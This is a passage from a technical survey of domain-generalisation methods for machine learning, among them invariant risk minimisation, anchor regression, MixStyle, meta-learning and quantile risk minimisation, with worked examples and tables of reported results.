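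Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in a linear model this objective equals the largest expected squared error over a set of shifted domains. These shifts occur only in directions where the sources already differ, and can be up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large as those in the sources.

One example of anchor regression has a single input $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and the label $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$. The anchor $A$ is $+1$ in half the data and $-1$ in the other half, $H$ is a hidden variable, and $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1, but pooled regression gives 1.67 because $X$ is correlated with $H$. Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ gives 1.29. The table shows the expected squared errors, calculated from these equations, when a new domain replaces $A$ with a fixed shift.

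| Shift in the input | Pooled regression | Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as in the sources | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the lowest error only when the shift is large. In a second example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the shift acts on the hidden variable instead of the input, and the causal coefficient does worse than both pooled and anchor regression at every size of shift. The causal coefficient protects against interventions on the inputs, but not against changes in an unmeasured cause of the label. Anchor regression can handle such changes, and even interventions on the label, if the sources already differ in the same direction.

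In the colour-and-shape example, anchor regression gives the same result as pooled regression for every value of $\gamma$. Colour, shape and label each have the same average in every domain, so the average errors are all zero and the penalty has no effect. The domains differ in the correlation between colour and label, which anchor regression does not penalise.

### Learning an invariant representation

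Testing subsets of inputs makes little sense for images, because no set of pixels causes an animal to be a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore learn the features as well. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation $\phi$ and a classifier $w$ that solve

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\; \sum_{k=1}^K R_{P^k}(w\circ\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_{P^k}(\bar w\circ\phi) \;\text{ for every } k.$$

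The constraint requires one classifier to make the best possible use of the features in every source. With squared error or cross-entropy, a given feature value must then have the same average label in every source where it occurs.

In the colour-and-shape example, a classifier that uses only colour should be 90% confident in source 1 and 80% confident in source 2. No single classifier can be both, so colour alone violates the constraint. Colour and shape together also violate it, because the label probabilities for images where they conflict differ between the sources. Shape alone satisfies it, with 75% confidence in both. A representation that discards everything also satisfies it but has higher risk, so IRM selects shape. This result depends on the loss, because under 0-1 loss the best colour-only classifier predicts the label that colour indicates in both sources. Colour would then satisfy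 the constraint, and IRM would select it.

The problem is hard to solve directly because it has two levels. To check whether a representation satisfies the constraint, a learner has to find the best classifier for each source, and then repeat this whenever the representation changes. The practical version, IRMv1, has $\phi$ output the prediction itself and replaces the classifier with a multiplier $w$ fixed at 1:

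$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{k=1}^K \left[ R_{P^k}(\phi) + \beta \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_{P^k}(w\,\phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

The derivative is zero when scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would not reduce the risk in that source. Arjovsky and colleagues show that a more obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each source, behaves badly. As the representation shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier in each source scales it back up, so the penalty jumps at the point where the feature disappears.

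If colour, shape and label are coded as $+1$ and $-1$ and the loss is half the squared error, a prediction of $c$ times colour has derivative $c(c-0.8)$ in source 1 and $c(c-0.6)$ in source 2. Both are zero only at $c=0$, which ignores colour. A prediction of $c$ times shape has derivative $c(c-0.5)$ in both sources, which is zero at $c=0.5$. Without the gradient penalty, the best $c$ for colour is 0.7, which gives a total risk of 0.51, compared with 0.75 for shape at $c=0.5$. The squared derivatives for colour then add up to 0.0098, while those for shape are zero, so shape has the lower objective once the penalty weight $\beta$ exceeds about 24.

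Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, with these accuracies:

| | Sources | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using only shape | 75% | 75% |

The network trained with IRMv1 lost much of its source accuracy, but its test accuracy came within about six points of that of a network trained without colour. However, Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues used test accuracy to help choose its settings. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with a squared loss and 100 random choices of settings. IRMv1 clearly beat pooled training in test loss, but selecting the network that did best on source data would have given a notably worse test loss than always predicting zero.

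IRM's success also depended on how the images were coloured. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that when each label had two colours, the original IRM code did no better than pooled training, while a greyscale network worked perfectly. This may be because the labels had no colours in common, in which case colour would have identified the label perfectly in every source, and the sources would have provided no evidence against relying on it.

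### How many sources IRM needs

A rule that is invariant across the sources may not be invariant elsewhere. For a linear representation that keeps $r$ dimensions of $d$ inputs, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that about $d - r + d/r$ sources are enough to rule this out, if the sources are sufficiently varied. With 1,000 inputs and 10 dimensions, the formula gives about 1,090 sources. They call the theorem pessimistic and note that two sources are often enough in practice, as on Colored MNIST.

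*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how many source domains IRM needs in a simple model of the data. Each example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and $d_e$ spurious features, whose average for each label varies between domains. All features have Gaussian noise, and the learner sees only a mixture of them. If the mixture is linear and there are more than $d_e$ source domains, then under mild conditions every useful linear solution that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features. With $d_e$ or fewer, there is generally a solution that satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower source risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over the invariant predictor even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

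This happens because several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose two measures of stain colour average 2 and 1 for tumour slides at one hospital, and 1 and 2 at another. The averages for healthy slides are the negatives of these, and the noise is the same everywhere. Neither measure alone has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 3 for tumours and $-3$ for healthy slides at both hospitals, so IRM keeps it. Data from a third hospital, where both measures average 2 for tumours, would show that the sum is unstable too. The colour-and-shape example has one spurious feature and two sources, so IRM's success there is consistent with the theorem. Photographs may differ in many ways, including background, lighting and camera, but a typical PACS experiment has only three sources.

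Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a non-linear model can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly and still fail in a new domain. They construct a predictor as follows:

1. Draw a ball around the average spurious features of each class in each source, large enough to contain almost all of its examples.
2. Inside the balls, predict from the invariant features alone.
3. Outside the balls, predict from all the features, as pooled training would.

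On the source domains, this predictor is nearly identical to the best invariant one. The share of source examples outside the balls shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows, and the gradient penalty shrinks with it. In a test domain far from the sources, almost every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like pooled training. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong about 97% of the time or more. The same argument applies to several related penalties, including V-REx.

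The proof shows that a predictor can have a small penalty on the sources without being invariant elsewhere. It does not show that training a neural network would produce such a predictor, though Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this predictor would often be preferred because its risk outside the balls is slightly lower. Kamath and colleagues observe that the construction also needs sources that barely overlap, so that the model can distinguish examples like those in the sources and treat the rest differently. In the colour-and-shape example, no predictor can do this, because all four combinations of colour and shape occur in every domain.

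Rosenfeld and colleagues also argue that if the sources did cover the space of possible domains, pooled or worst-case training should do as well as IRM. This argument is less convincing when the sources overlap in their inputs but differ in their correlations. In the colour-and-shape example, both pooled and worst-case training produce a rule based on colour, even though every kind of test image also appears in the sources.

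### What the gradient penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues also found that IRMv1 can have a higher test loss than pooled training, even in a two-feature example with unlimited data. They change the probabilities so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain, while colour agrees 80% of the time in source 1, 75% in source 2 and 10% in the test domain. Shape is now the stronger signal, and all the methods follow it when the two conflict, so they differ only in how confident their predictions are. The exact solution to the original IRM problem uses shape alone and has a test loss of 0.18. Pooled training, which also uses colour, has a test loss of 0.28. IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty relies on colour even more than pooled training does, and its test loss is 0.38.

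The penalty fails because it checks only whether scaling all the predictions together would help. When colour and shape agree, the IRMv1 solution assigns a probability of 98% to the label they both indicate, above the correct 97% in source 1 and 96% in source 2. When they conflict, it assigns 65% to the label that shape indicates, below the correct 69% and 75%. The solution is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, and the two errors cancel exactly in both sources. They would also cancel for any other reliability of colour. Adding more sources does not change the solution as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each.

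The failure was milder with real networks and images. IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same test loss on a version of Colored MNIST with these probabilities. The disadvantage of IRMv1 was clearer with a network that processed colour and shape separately, as in the two-feature example.

Sampling error causes the opposite problem, where an overly strict penalty removes useful features. In finite samples, even the measured reliability of shape differs slightly between sources. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by shifting the probabilities in three sources by up to half a percentage point. Only the predictor that always outputs zero then satisfied the strict form of the linear constraint. They suggest increasing the penalty with the amount of data, but it is unclear how to choose its strength.

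*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a similar collapse. On two versions of Colored MNIST, one way of training IRMv1 gave a loss of 0.69 in both the sources and the test domain. With cross-entropy, that is the loss from giving both labels a probability of 50% for every image, a prediction that is perfectly invariant across domains but useless for classification.

Even the exact IRM problem can have more than one useful solution. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of domains in which either of two inputs gives an invariant predictor. IRM chooses the predictor with the lower average risk on the sources, but the other has the lower worst-case risk over the whole family. The predictors' risks can vary across domains because the distributions of the inputs change, even though the label probabilities given each input do not.

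### Repairs

Some of these problems come from IRMv1, not from the idea of invariance. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two sources are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant across a family of domains, if the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the domains vary analytically with some parameter. Analytic variation is a strong condition, because behaviour over a small range of the parameter then determines behaviour everywhere, but the colour-and-shape example satisfies it. The theorem applies to the full IRM constraint, and their guarantee for the linear version needs infinitely many sources.

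Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), from *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022), avoids the penalty. It assumes a standard data model with invariant and spurious features, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' analysis. The simplest version, ISR-Mean, computes the average features of one class in each source, finds the directions in which these averages differ, and trains a classifier on the remaining directions. ISR-Mean cannot get stuck in a local minimum. With $d_s$ spurious dimensions, it needs $d_s + 1$ sources, the same number as IRM in the linear case. In the example with two stain measures, data from two hospitals would let it remove the difference between the measures but not their sum, so it would also need a third hospital.

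A second version, ISR-Cov, needs a number of sources that does not grow with the number of spurious dimensions. It compares sources by how the features vary and covary within a class. If both stain measures were noisier at one hospital than at the other, two hospitals would be enough to identify both as spurious. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends ISR-Mean to regression and to problems with $k$ classes. With $k$ classes, about $d_s/k + 1$ sources are enough because each class provides its own set of averages. ISR can also process the features of an already trained network, which raised worst-case accuracy on three real image and text datasets in the 2022 experiments.

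These guarantees require the invariant features to have the same distribution within each class in every domain. In the smoking example, patients with lung disease will smoke more on average at the hospital with more smokers, so ISR-Mean would discard smoking as spurious, even though it is a stable cause. ISR therefore resembles matching feature distributions within each label, and it excludes some differences between domains that the causal assumption allows.

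*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* also conditions on the label. Its method, MRI, keeps the average features for each label the same across domains, whereas IRM keeps the average label for each feature value the same. With the better of two training procedures for each method, MRI had a test loss of 0.64 on the first version of Colored MNIST, compared with 0.69 for IRMv1 and 0.58 for a network given only the invariant information. On the second version, the losses were 0.29 for MRI, 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.24 for the network given only the invariant information.

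Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, address a different weakness: an invariant representation can still leave out some of the causes. They train a second representation with the first. Together, the two must contain all the information about the label, and they must be independent of each other among examples with the same label. They prove that under their causal model, these conditions and invariance together recover all the causal features and nothing else. In their experiments, TCRI had similar average accuracy to other methods and higher accuracy on the worst domain.

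The proof assumes that any representation containing an effect of the label will fail the invariance condition. But in the example with two stain measures, their sum satisfies the condition. If the two measures have equal and independent noise, their sum and difference are also independent within each class, so the first representation could contain the sum and the second the difference. The new condition therefore does not remove the need for more sources.

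Even a perfect method for finding invariant rules helps only if pooled training relies on unstable relations. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that this may be uncommon when people label the inputs by looking at them, as with photographs of animals. If annotators in every domain follow the same almost deterministic rule, the label probabilities given an image are already stable, and pooled training has a good chance of succeeding. Arjovsky and colleagues expect invariance to be more useful when the label comes from another source, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

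More recently, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaos Is a LADDER* that the domain can change how the label depends even on its causes, in which case no fixed rule is right everywhere. Their method separates features that predict the label from features that describe a domain's style, and trains a classifier for each source on the label-predicting features. At prediction time, it gives more weight to the classifiers from sources whose style is closest to that of the unlabelled test images. For photographs of animals in a cloudy forest, for example, it would rely mostly on classifiers trained on other forests. Jiang and colleagues report higher accuracy on satellite images and wildlife camera photographs. The method assumes that domains with similar styles have similar rules, rather than that one rule holds in all of them, so it could fail at a hospital whose scans resemble those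 from the sources but whose doctors define the disease differently.

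## Simulating new domains during training

Methods that search for invariant rules can use only the differences among their source domains. If every source hospital uses the same dark stain, comparing the hospitals cannot show how a classifier would perform on a light one. But a developer who knows that stains vary can recolour the slides, keep their labels, and train on both versions.

Simulating new domains during training assumes that the test domain differs from the sources by a change that the learner can imitate and that does not affect the label. Methods differ in which change they simulate. Mixup and MixStyle make new examples by blending existing ones. Model-based domain generalisation learns a transformation from the source images. Meta-learning methods use the difference between one source and the rest to simulate the difference between the sources and the test domain.

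### Blending examples and styles

Mixup picks two training examples, which can come from different sources, and a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It then trains on their average:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, a dog and a horse become a double exposure whose label is 70% dog and 30% horse.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FIXED*, point out that Mixup blends domains as well as classes. If one image is a photograph and the other a sketch, the result may look much more like one of the two classes than its label implies. They therefore apply Mixup to features from domain-adversarial training, which has already removed much of the domain information, and add a loss that pushes the classes apart. Their method beat the best competing method by 6.5% on average at recognising people's activities from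 sensor data.

MixStyle blends only the style of the images. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, start from the observation that the early layers of an image network record style in simple statistics. Each channel of a layer responds to some visual pattern at every position in the image. Let $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ be the mean and standard deviation of a channel's responses to image $x$, and let $x'$ be a second image. MixStyle computes

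$$\mu_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\mu(x) + (1-\lambda)\mu(x'), \qquad \sigma_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\sigma(x) + (1-\lambda)\sigma(x'),$$

and replaces the responses to $x$ with

$$\sigma_{\text{mix}}\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu_{\text{mix}}.$$

Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for a photograph, and mean 6 and standard deviation 3 for a sketch. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the blended mean is 3 and the blended standard deviation is 1.5. A response of 3 in the photograph is one standard deviation above the photograph's mean, so it becomes 4.5, which is one standard deviation above the blended mean. The layout of the image doesn't change, so the photograph keeps its label.

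Both methods mainly generate data that lies between the sources. Since $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, a blended mean always lies between the two original means, so no blend in the example could have a style mean of 8. Lu and colleagues show that Mixup, on average, shrinks every example towards the centre of the training data. Blends can still fall outside the convex hull of the source distributions. If one source contains only black images and the other only white ones, averaging an image from each gives grey, but a mixture of the two sources contains only black and white images. Lu and colleagues argue that blending covers more domains, but they represent blended data as a mixture of the sources and so do not account for this difference.

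On PACS, MixStyle improved on an ordinary network, while general-purpose alterations of the images did not:

| Training method | Average accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.5% |
| Mixup | 78.5% |
| Cutout (blanks out part of the image) | 78.3% |
| CutMix (pastes in part of another image) | 76.8% |
| MixStyle, random pairs | 82.8% |
| MixStyle, pairs from different sources | 83.7% |

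Accuracy on sketches rose from 69.2% to 75.9%, although sketches do not obviously lie between photographs, paintings and cartoons. A network that has learned to ignore some variation in style may also ignore more extreme variation, but the method does not guarantee this.

MixStyle's performance depends heavily on which blocks of the network it is applied to. Zhou and colleagues found that the last of the network's four blocks carries information about the label instead of the style. Applying MixStyle with random pairs to the first three blocks gave the 82.8% in the table, but applying it to all four gave 75.6%, worse than no augmentation. They also found that the choice of augmentation mattered in recognising the same person across cameras. Randomly erasing parts of the image, a standard technique in that field, lowered the average precision from 19.3% to 14.3% on a new set of cameras, whereas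 MixStyle raised it to 23.8%.

### Learning the transformation

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, suppose that every image starts from an underlying $x$, such as the cells on a slide, which domain $e$ displays as $G(x,e)$, with that hospital's stain and lighting. They assume that the display has no effect on the label probabilities. They then consider only predictors that give the same answer for every display of the same $x$. Such a predictor has the same risk in every domain, so the search for the lowest worst-case risk becomes an ordinary risk minimisation with a constraint:

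$$\min_f R(f) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x) = f(G(x,e)) \;\text{ for almost every } x \text{ and every } e.$$

Nobody knows the true $G$ for tissue slides, so Robey and colleagues learn an approximation. They train an image-translation network on the source images, without labels, to split each image into content and style and to redraw the content in a new style. They also relax the constraint, so that the average difference between predictions only has to stay below a small margin. Each training step then works as follows:

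1. Take a batch of source images and redraw each one in a randomly chosen style.
2. Measure the prediction loss on the originals, and how much the predictions change between each original and its redrawn version.
3. Update the classifier to reduce the loss plus $\lambda$ times the change, where $\lambda$ is now a penalty weight.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if the change exceeds the margin, and otherwise lower it, but never below zero.

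The gains over pooled training ranged from tiny to very large:

| Accuracy in held-out domains | Pooled training | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 73.3% | 94.8% |
| FMoW (aerial images of land use) | 51.3% | 52.3% |
| PACS | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| VLCS | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Colored MNIST, average of three domains | 36.7% | 68.5% |

The method did best where much of the difference between domains is in colour and brightness, which the translation network can change. On VLCS, whose domains are all photographs, CORAL did better, with an accuracy of 78.7%. On PACS, accuracy on sketches rose from 74.8% to 85.2%, but accuracy on paintings fell from 83.2% to 80.6%. Galstyan and colleagues' frozen, pretrained features reached 92.3% on Camelyon17 without any learned transformation, which makes the method's result there less remarkable.

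Robey and colleagues also replaced the learned transformation on Camelyon17 with standard alterations: changes of brightness and contrast, colour jitter, and random combinations of many operations. These also worked well as long as the constraint on the predictions was kept, but the learned transformation gave the highest accuracy.

The constraint mattered even more on Colored MNIST. When the test domain had reversed colours, the full method reached 63.5%, compared with 10.0% for pooled training and 10.2% for Mixup. Simply adding the redrawn images to the training data gave only 22.5%. In theory, that should have been enough, because if the copies had random colours, colour would agree with the label in 67.5% of the combined data, less often than shape does. Perhaps the translation network often left the colour unchanged, or the classifier learned to tell copies from originals.

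### Knowing what to randomise

In the colour-and-shape example, giving every training image a random colour makes colour uninformative about the label, so the learner relies on shape and its error is 25% in every domain. But someone who thought shape was the nuisance could randomise shape instead. The learner would then rely on colour and misclassify 90% of the test images. The source data support this wrong choice, because colour predicts the labels there better than shape does.

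The decision to randomise colour therefore has to come from outside the data. Robey and colleagues chose a translation network that preserves content and varies style, including colour, although they did not specify that colour was misleading. Their assumption about labels is false here, as they acknowledge for Colored MNIST. In source 1, an image whose shape indicates the first label has that label 96% of the time if the colour agrees and 25% of the time if it does not. Forcing the same prediction for both discards information that is useful in the sources, which helps only because the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain.

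The same alteration would do harm in other tasks. Changing the colours in photographs of patients may help a model work with a new camera, but it could hide the yellow skin that a model uses to detect jaundice. Targeted augmentation works better than generic augmentation when the developer can identify something that varies between domains and has no bearing on the label, and can change it without changing anything else.

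### Holding out a source in each step

Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), which Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, introduced, does not require a description of the change. It uses the sources themselves to simulate a new domain. Each training step has four parts:

1. Split the sources at random into a training group and a held-out group.
2. Compute the loss $F(\theta)$ on the training group, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and take a trial step to $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla F(\theta)$.
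3. Compute the loss $G(\theta')$ on the held-out group after the trial step.
4. Return to $\theta$ and update it to reduce the combined objective

$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ and the weight $\beta$ are settings. For a small $\alpha$, the objective is approximately

$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta).$$

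The first two terms are ordinary training on all the sources. The last term favours parameters at which the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that reduces the loss on the training group also reduces it on the held-out group. The exact update needs second derivatives because the trial step depends on $\theta$. *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation* (2026), a speech-deepfake paper, describes a first-order form that needs less computation because it treats the direction of the trial step as fixed.

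Li and colleagues illustrated the idea with nine artificial domains, in which the true boundary between two classes was a diagonal line with a different bend in each domain. After training on eight, the pooled network's boundary curved in one corner, while MLDG's was nearly straight. On PACS, MLDG raised accuracy from 67.2% to 70.0%. With $\alpha = 0$, which removes the trial step, accuracy was 67.9%, so most of the gain came from that step. In a later comparison by Robey and colleagues, MLDG had no advantage on PACS, scoring 82.9% against 83.0% for pooled training.

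Holding out a source during training helps simulate a new domain only if that source differs from the others in a way that affects the model's accuracy. *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that some changes in the type of fake speech greatly reduced a detector's accuracy while others did not. When the shift was strong, the gradients from the held-out data and the remaining training data often pointed in opposing directions, which makes it harder to find an update that improves performance on both.

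In the colour-and-shape example, every simulated test favours the wrong rule, because colour predicts better than shape on whichever source is held out and no source contains the reversal. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, MLDG's accuracy in the reversed domain was 10.0%, the same as for pooled training. When the reversed domain was added to the sources, MLDG scored about 50% on each of the other two domains, no better than guessing.

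### Steps that help every source

Fish directly rewards agreement between the gradients from different sources. If $g_k$ is the gradient of the risk on source $k$, Fish aims to minimise the total risk minus a multiple of the sum of the inner products $g_i\cdot g_j$ over all pairs of sources. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), which introduced Fish, tracked these inner products on one artificial and five real datasets. They were higher at the end of training with Fish than with pooled training on all six. Fish therefore increases agreement between the sources, but this agreement may not extend to the test domain.

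In the colour-and-shape example, suppose that both features and the label are coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the loss is half the squared error, and the model has already found the best shape rule, which predicts 0.5 times shape. The derivative of the risk with respect to the weight on colour is $-0.6$ in source 1 and $-0.45$ in source 2, while the derivative for shape is zero in both. The two gradients point in the same direction, so a gradient descent step makes the model start using colour. In the test domain the derivative for colour is $+0.6$, so the same step makes the predictions worse. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) argues more generally that spurious features often drive the dominant gradient direction, so aligning gradients can strengthen them.

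Fishr instead computes a gradient for each training example, takes the variance of these gradients within each source, and penalises differences in that variance between sources (*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, 2023). This can detect the problem with colour, because the variance for a classifier that receives only colour is 0.36 in source 1 and 0.64 in source 2, whereas for one that receives only shape it is 0.75 in both. A strong enough penalty would therefore favour shape. *Fishr* (2021) relates the method to V-REx, and here both methods rely on colour being less reliable in one source than in the other.

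A recent method in this line, SAGE, combines gradient agreement with a preference for flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, assume that the sources are random draws from a population of domains. With a single parameter, their approximation for the excess risk in that population, compared with the best possible parameter, is

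$$\frac{v}{2Kh} + \frac{\sigma^2 h}{2},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the gradient between domains at the best parameter, $h$ is the average curvature of the loss, and $\sigma$ is the size of random errors in the trained parameter. A flatter loss lowers the second term but raises the first, because the optimum then moves further when the sources disagree. A method that looks only at flatness can therefore miss the effect of disagreement.

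At each step, SAGE measures the average cosine similarity $S$ between the sources' gradients and adds random noise in proportion to $1-S$, to push the model away from regions where the sources conflict. It also computes the update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flat regions. Ballas and Diou acknowledge that they have not proved that either mechanism reduces the term that motivated it. SAGE's accuracy averaged 78.9% over five image datasets, compared with 75.5% for pooled training. On OfficeHome, it scored 87.1%, compared with 84.1% for pooled training, and removing the noise lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 points, to 86.8%.

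## Domains as random draws, and how many are needed

Ballas and Diou's formula relies on the meta-distribution view, in which the source and test domains are all random draws from one distribution $\mu$ over domains. Each domain is then a single data point about $\mu$. A dataset of a million patients from three hospitals contains plenty of information about those hospitals, but it is a sample of only three for estimating how hospitals vary.

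Treating domains as random draws allows test domains far outside the hull of the sources, but a small sample can easily miss rare kinds of domain. Suppose that colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in nine out of ten domains and only 10% of the time in the rest. The probability that a sample includes none of these reversed domains is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ with two sources, 0.12 with twenty and 0.04 with thirty.

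The calculation works only if the sources are random draws from the same population as the test domain. Hospitals that share data are often large research centres, and a rural clinic does not belong to that population. Thirty research centres could all lack something that is common in rural clinics.

### Average, quantile and almost every domain

A learner who accepts the assumption still has to choose a goal. The learner can aim for low average risk, $\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}[R_P(f)]$, or for risk that stays below some level $t$ with high probability, say in 90% of domains. The strictest goal is low risk in almost every domain, which is the same as the worst-case goal except that it ignores domains with probability zero.

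The goals favour different rules when a tenth of domains reverse the colours:

| | Shape rule | Colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 25% | 22.5% |
| Highest error in the best 90% of domains | 25% | 15% |
| Highest error in the best 95% of domains | 25% | 90% |
| Highest error in almost every domain | 25% | 90% |

If a share $p$ of domains is reversed, colour's average error is $0.15 + 0.75p$, so colour beats shape on average when $p$ is below about 13%. A company that cares about total errors across thousands of sites might reasonably choose colour, but a patient at a reversed hospital would be much better off with shape.

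A low average does give some protection if the risk varies little between domains. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, use a standard inequality to show that, with probability at least $1-\kappa$, a new domain's risk is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}[R_P(f)] + \sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{Var}_{P\sim\mu}[R_P(f)]}.$$

If the average error is 20% and its standard deviation across domains is 5 percentage points, the error is at most 35% in at least 90% of domains. But this bound uses the variance across the whole population of domains, and, as Li and colleagues point out, making the risks equal on the sources does not necessarily make them equal elsewhere.

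### Minimising a quantile

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that average risk gives too little protection and that worst-case training is too cautious. They let the user choose a probability $q$ and solve

$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(f)\le t\big]\ge q.$$

The solution is the predictor whose risk has the lowest $q$-quantile over domains. Setting $q=0.5$ minimises the median risk, and setting $q=1$ minimises the worst risk over all domains except a set of probability zero. Banks use the same kind of quantile, called "value at risk", to limit investment losses.

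Nobody knows the true distribution of risks, so the practical algorithm estimates it from the sources:

1. Compute the predictor's risk on each source.
2. Place a small bell curve on each of these risks and average the curves to get a smooth distribution.
3. Find the $q$-quantile of that distribution.
4. Adjust the predictor to lower the quantile, and repeat.

Without the smoothing, no estimated quantile could exceed the largest source risk, which amounts to assuming that no new domain is harder than the hardest source. The tails of the bell curves extend beyond that risk, but how far depends on the curves' width, and a handful of sources provide little information about the right width.

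A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the risks, so the estimated quantile is their mean plus $z_q$ times their standard deviation. In the original colour-and-shape example, the colour classifier has an error of 10% on one source and 20% on the other, which gives a mean of 15% and a sample standard deviation of 7.1 points. The shape classifier has an error of 25% on both. Colour's estimated quantile exceeds shape's when $z_q$ is above 1.41, or $q$ above about 0.92. As with risk extrapolation, the method rejects colour only because its error differs between the sources.

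As $q$ approaches 1, the weight on the standard deviation grows without limit, and the method favours predictors whose risk is the same in every domain. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method converges to the best such predictor. In a linear model with squared error, this is the causal predictor, provided that the causal predictor's risk is the same in every domain and the domains are varied enough. Their assumptions are weaker than those Krueger and colleagues made for risk extrapolation.

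The estimated quantile provably approaches the true one as the numbers of domains and examples grow, whatever the kind of shift. In a simulated regression with 1,000 domains, the predictor trained for a given quantile had the lowest test risk at that quantile. The estimates became less accurate with fewer domains. With only a few domains, a larger $q$ still means more caution, but $q=0.9$ is not a 90% guarantee.

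On Colored MNIST, quantile minimisation reached 71.4% accuracy in the reversed domain when it followed a period of pooled training, but only 53.4% without it. Pooled training alone reached 27.9%, V-REx 71.6%, and a network trained on greyscale images 72.1%.

The iWildCam collection of wildlife photographs is a better test because it has many domains. Each domain is one automatic camera, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. The task is to identify 182 species. The table gives the test loss.

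| | Mean | Median camera | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $q=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, $q=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $q=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training for the 90% quantile gave the lowest loss at that quantile, and training for the 99% quantile gave the lowest loss on the worst camera. Both also beat pooled training on the mean, which is odd because the mean is much closer to what pooled training minimises. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras are harder than the training ones and so not drawn from the same population. If the second explanation is right, the method did well on a dataset that violates its main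 assumption.

On a collection of molecules with 44,930 training domains, quantile minimisation with $q=0.99$ reduced the loss on the worst test domain from 16.04 to 7.16, while the mean loss rose from 0.051 to 0.053. The domains contain 3.6 molecules on average, so a few odd molecules could account for the high loss on the worst one. The figures for IRM and group DRO at each quantile are identical to those for the wildlife photographs, presumably by mistake, so they cannot be used for comparison. On five image collections with four or six domains each, too few to measure quantiles, quantile minimisation averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for pooled training.

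### Counting domains

It is easy to work out how many domains are enough to test a single predictor chosen in advance. If the predictor fails in a tenth of all domains, it has only a 4% chance of doing well in thirty random ones, so success in all thirty is good evidence that it fails in fewer than a tenth. But a learner chooses among many predictors after seeing the source domains, and one of them may do well in all thirty by luck. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, work out how many domains are needed to make this unlikely.

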